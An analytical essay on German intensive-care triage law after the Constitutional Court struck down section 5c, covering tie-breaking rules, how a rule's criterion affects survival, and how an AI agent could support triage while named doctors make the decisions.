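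The ban can lead to more deaths. Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a 20% chance of surviving with it and none without it, while a newcomer has an 80% chance with it and 10% without. Moving the ventilator would raise the expected number of survivors from 0.3 to 0.8. Supporters of the ban reply that patients could then never rely on the treatment they were receiving, and a disabled patient would have particular reason to fear each new arrival. Germany's disability council wants every state to keep the ban, according to its April 2026 statement, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. The ban would protect treatment that still makes medical sense, so doctors could stop treatment that no longer helps.

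Fourteen doctors challenged section 5c with the support of their union, the Marburger Bund. In an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November, the Constitutional Court declared the section void. It reasoned that the section restricted doctors' professional freedom, and that such a restriction needs a valid law. The federal parliament had no power to pass section 5c, because the constitution leaves the subject to the states. As the disability council summarises the point, the section dealt with the consequences of a pandemic rather than helping to fight one. Two of the eight judges dissented.

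The court did not decide whether the criterion, the ban or the two-doctor requirement was acceptable in substance. It also dismissed the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience, because they had not described specific treatment decisions. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), confirms that section 5c conflicts with the constitution's guarantee of occupational freedom and is void. The ruling is retroactive, so in law the section never took effect. The 2021 duty to protect disabled people remains.

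The states have been slow to fill the gap. Two days after the ruling was published, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, 2025), a paper by the federal and state disability commissioners, called for uniform rules without delay. In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, Wahlen (2025) asked the Berlin government which interim rules applied there. It replied that the states were discussing a joint draft, but it named no interim rules.

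In January 2026, the Christian Democrats in Bremen's parliament proposed a state triage law and an interim rule until it was ready (CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, *Menschenwürde garantieren*, 2026). A uniform approach to triage was on the agenda when the state health ministers met in June (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). No state seems to have passed a triage law yet.

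### Which steps an agent could take

Much of a written protocol is arithmetic and record-keeping, which suits an agent, but the people named in the protocol should make the decisions about individual patients.

| Step | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Organ-failure score | Adds it up and flags missing or old results | Examine the patient and correct errors |
| Chance of surviving this illness | Offers an estimate with its range | Two doctors judge independently |
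| Priority | Applies the published points and finds ties | Triage officer assigns the bed |
| Reassessment | Tracks changes and sends reminders | Triage team decides whether treatment continues |
| Appeal | Recalculates and lists every input | Triage team rechecks a refusal; separate committee decides on a withdrawal |

An agent could undermine the two-doctor requirement without breaking it. If each doctor misjudges 20% of patients, and their errors are independent, both are wrong about 4% of patients. If both adopt the agent's estimate, and it is wrong for 10% of patients, both are wrong about that 10%. The agent should therefore withhold its estimate, and the first doctor's opinion, until both doctors have recorded their own.

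*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker et al., 2026) proposes that a human must step in when a decision passes a set limit, such as an irreversible outcome, and that the system record who that person was. Refusing someone the last ventilator would meet that condition. The paper, a short opinion piece without data, mentions that agents may eventually have to judge whether to take a ventilator from one patient to help another. Section 5c barred even doctors from making that decision. An agent working under such a ban should leave patients who are already receiving intensive care and still need it out of the comparison, even if moving one of them would save more lives.

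The agent's estimate can also break the rule. Age helps predict death, but section 5c required doctors to disregard it. Deleting age from the inputs would not be enough, because a model can partly infer it from a patient's medicines or earlier operations, and can infer disability from records of home care. The hospital would have to test whether patients with the same short-term chances of survival get different estimates because of age or disability. A legislature that wants to allow age as a predictor of survival but not as a reason to prefer the young needs to write that distinction into the rule.

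### When patients tie or no valid rule exists

Estimated survival chances of 71% and 70% are not meaningfully different, so a rule based on survival has to define a tie. Suppose a hospital treats differences of up to five points as ties, and three patients have chances of 72%, 70% and 66%. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first ranks above the third. The hospital can avoid this inconsistency by counting everyone within five points of the highest chance as tied, which here means the first two patients. Fixed bands like Pittsburgh's also avoid it, but a single SOFA point can move a patient into a lower-priority band.

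The Deutscher Behindertenrat's position would create many more ties. The council does not want doctors to compare patients' chances of survival when each has a real chance with intensive care, because the comparison invites discrimination, but it does not propose another way to choose.

These rules lead to different results for patients A and B from the intensive-care example. A is more likely than B to survive if given the bed, but the bed would raise B's chance of survival more.

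| Rule | Who gets the bed | Survivors per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term survival, as in section 5c | A | 105 |
| No comparison, with a draw | Either | 107.5 |
| Benefit from the bed | B | 110 |

Section 5c's criterion does worse here than drawing lots, because it leaves out how well A would do on the ward. It would do better if both patients were sure to die without the scarce resource, as may be true when that resource is a ventilator. The agent should apply whichever rule is in force, including its stated tie-breaker. If the rule has no tie-breaker, the agent should report the tie to the responsible person, and use a lottery only if the hospital has already adopted one.

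A court can also strike down a rule, as happened in Germany. An agent programmed with section 5c in 2023 could have gone on applying it after the court declared it void. The law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) points out that the section no longer binds doctors. Each rule in an agent should therefore carry its legal source, a review date and the name of the person who must confirm that it still applies. If nobody confirms it, the agent should stop ranking patients.

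Without an allocation rule, the agent can still collect the same facts on every patient, look for other beds, continue current treatment, and send all the competing cases to one named clinician, stating plainly that no rule is in force. It should ask that clinician to record the criterion as well as the choice. In Germany it should also leave out disability and long-term life expectancy, since the court's 2021 objections to using them still stand.

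### Public rules or the doctor's judgment

The best argument for fixed public rules is that other people can find their faults. Researchers could test SOFA on tens of thousands of stored records because the rule was written down and gave the same answer every time. Nobody can test a doctor's private judgment this way, and several experts told the Federal Constitutional Court that medical staff often misjudge the lives of disabled people and stereotype them without noticing. The disability council adds that protecting people from discrimination is not a medical skill, so parliaments should not leave it to doctors.

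But a fixed rule repeats its mistake for every patient it covers. A badly calibrated score in a state's crisis standards lowers the priority of Black patients throughout the state, beyond the one hospital a prejudiced doctor would affect. An agent would apply the score even more consistently than a tired triage team. Publishing the rule helps only if someone tests it and has the power to change it. Disability groups got Pennsylvania's criteria changed within weeks, but correcting a score takes new data and years of work.

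Doctors defend discretion by arguing that no rule can foresee every patient. In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom of treatment ranks highly", 2025), the Bremen medical association (Ärztekammer Bremen) welcomed that year's ruling. Two doctors from its region were among the complainants. A doctor may see that a patient with a SOFA score of 9 is already recovering, or that her high creatinine, the score's kidney measurement, is normal for her. A rule that ignored such facts would be less accurate and no fairer.

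This is a good reason to let doctors correct the estimates but a much weaker one to let them choose the criterion, because examining a patient does not tell a doctor whether priority should depend on short-term survival, benefit or a lottery. The Bremen motion would keep doctors' freedom to decide, but within clear legal limits. An agent could help enforce those limits by accepting any correction to a patient's chances that comes with a medical reason, and by sending the case to the triage officer when the reason given is the patient's age or disability.
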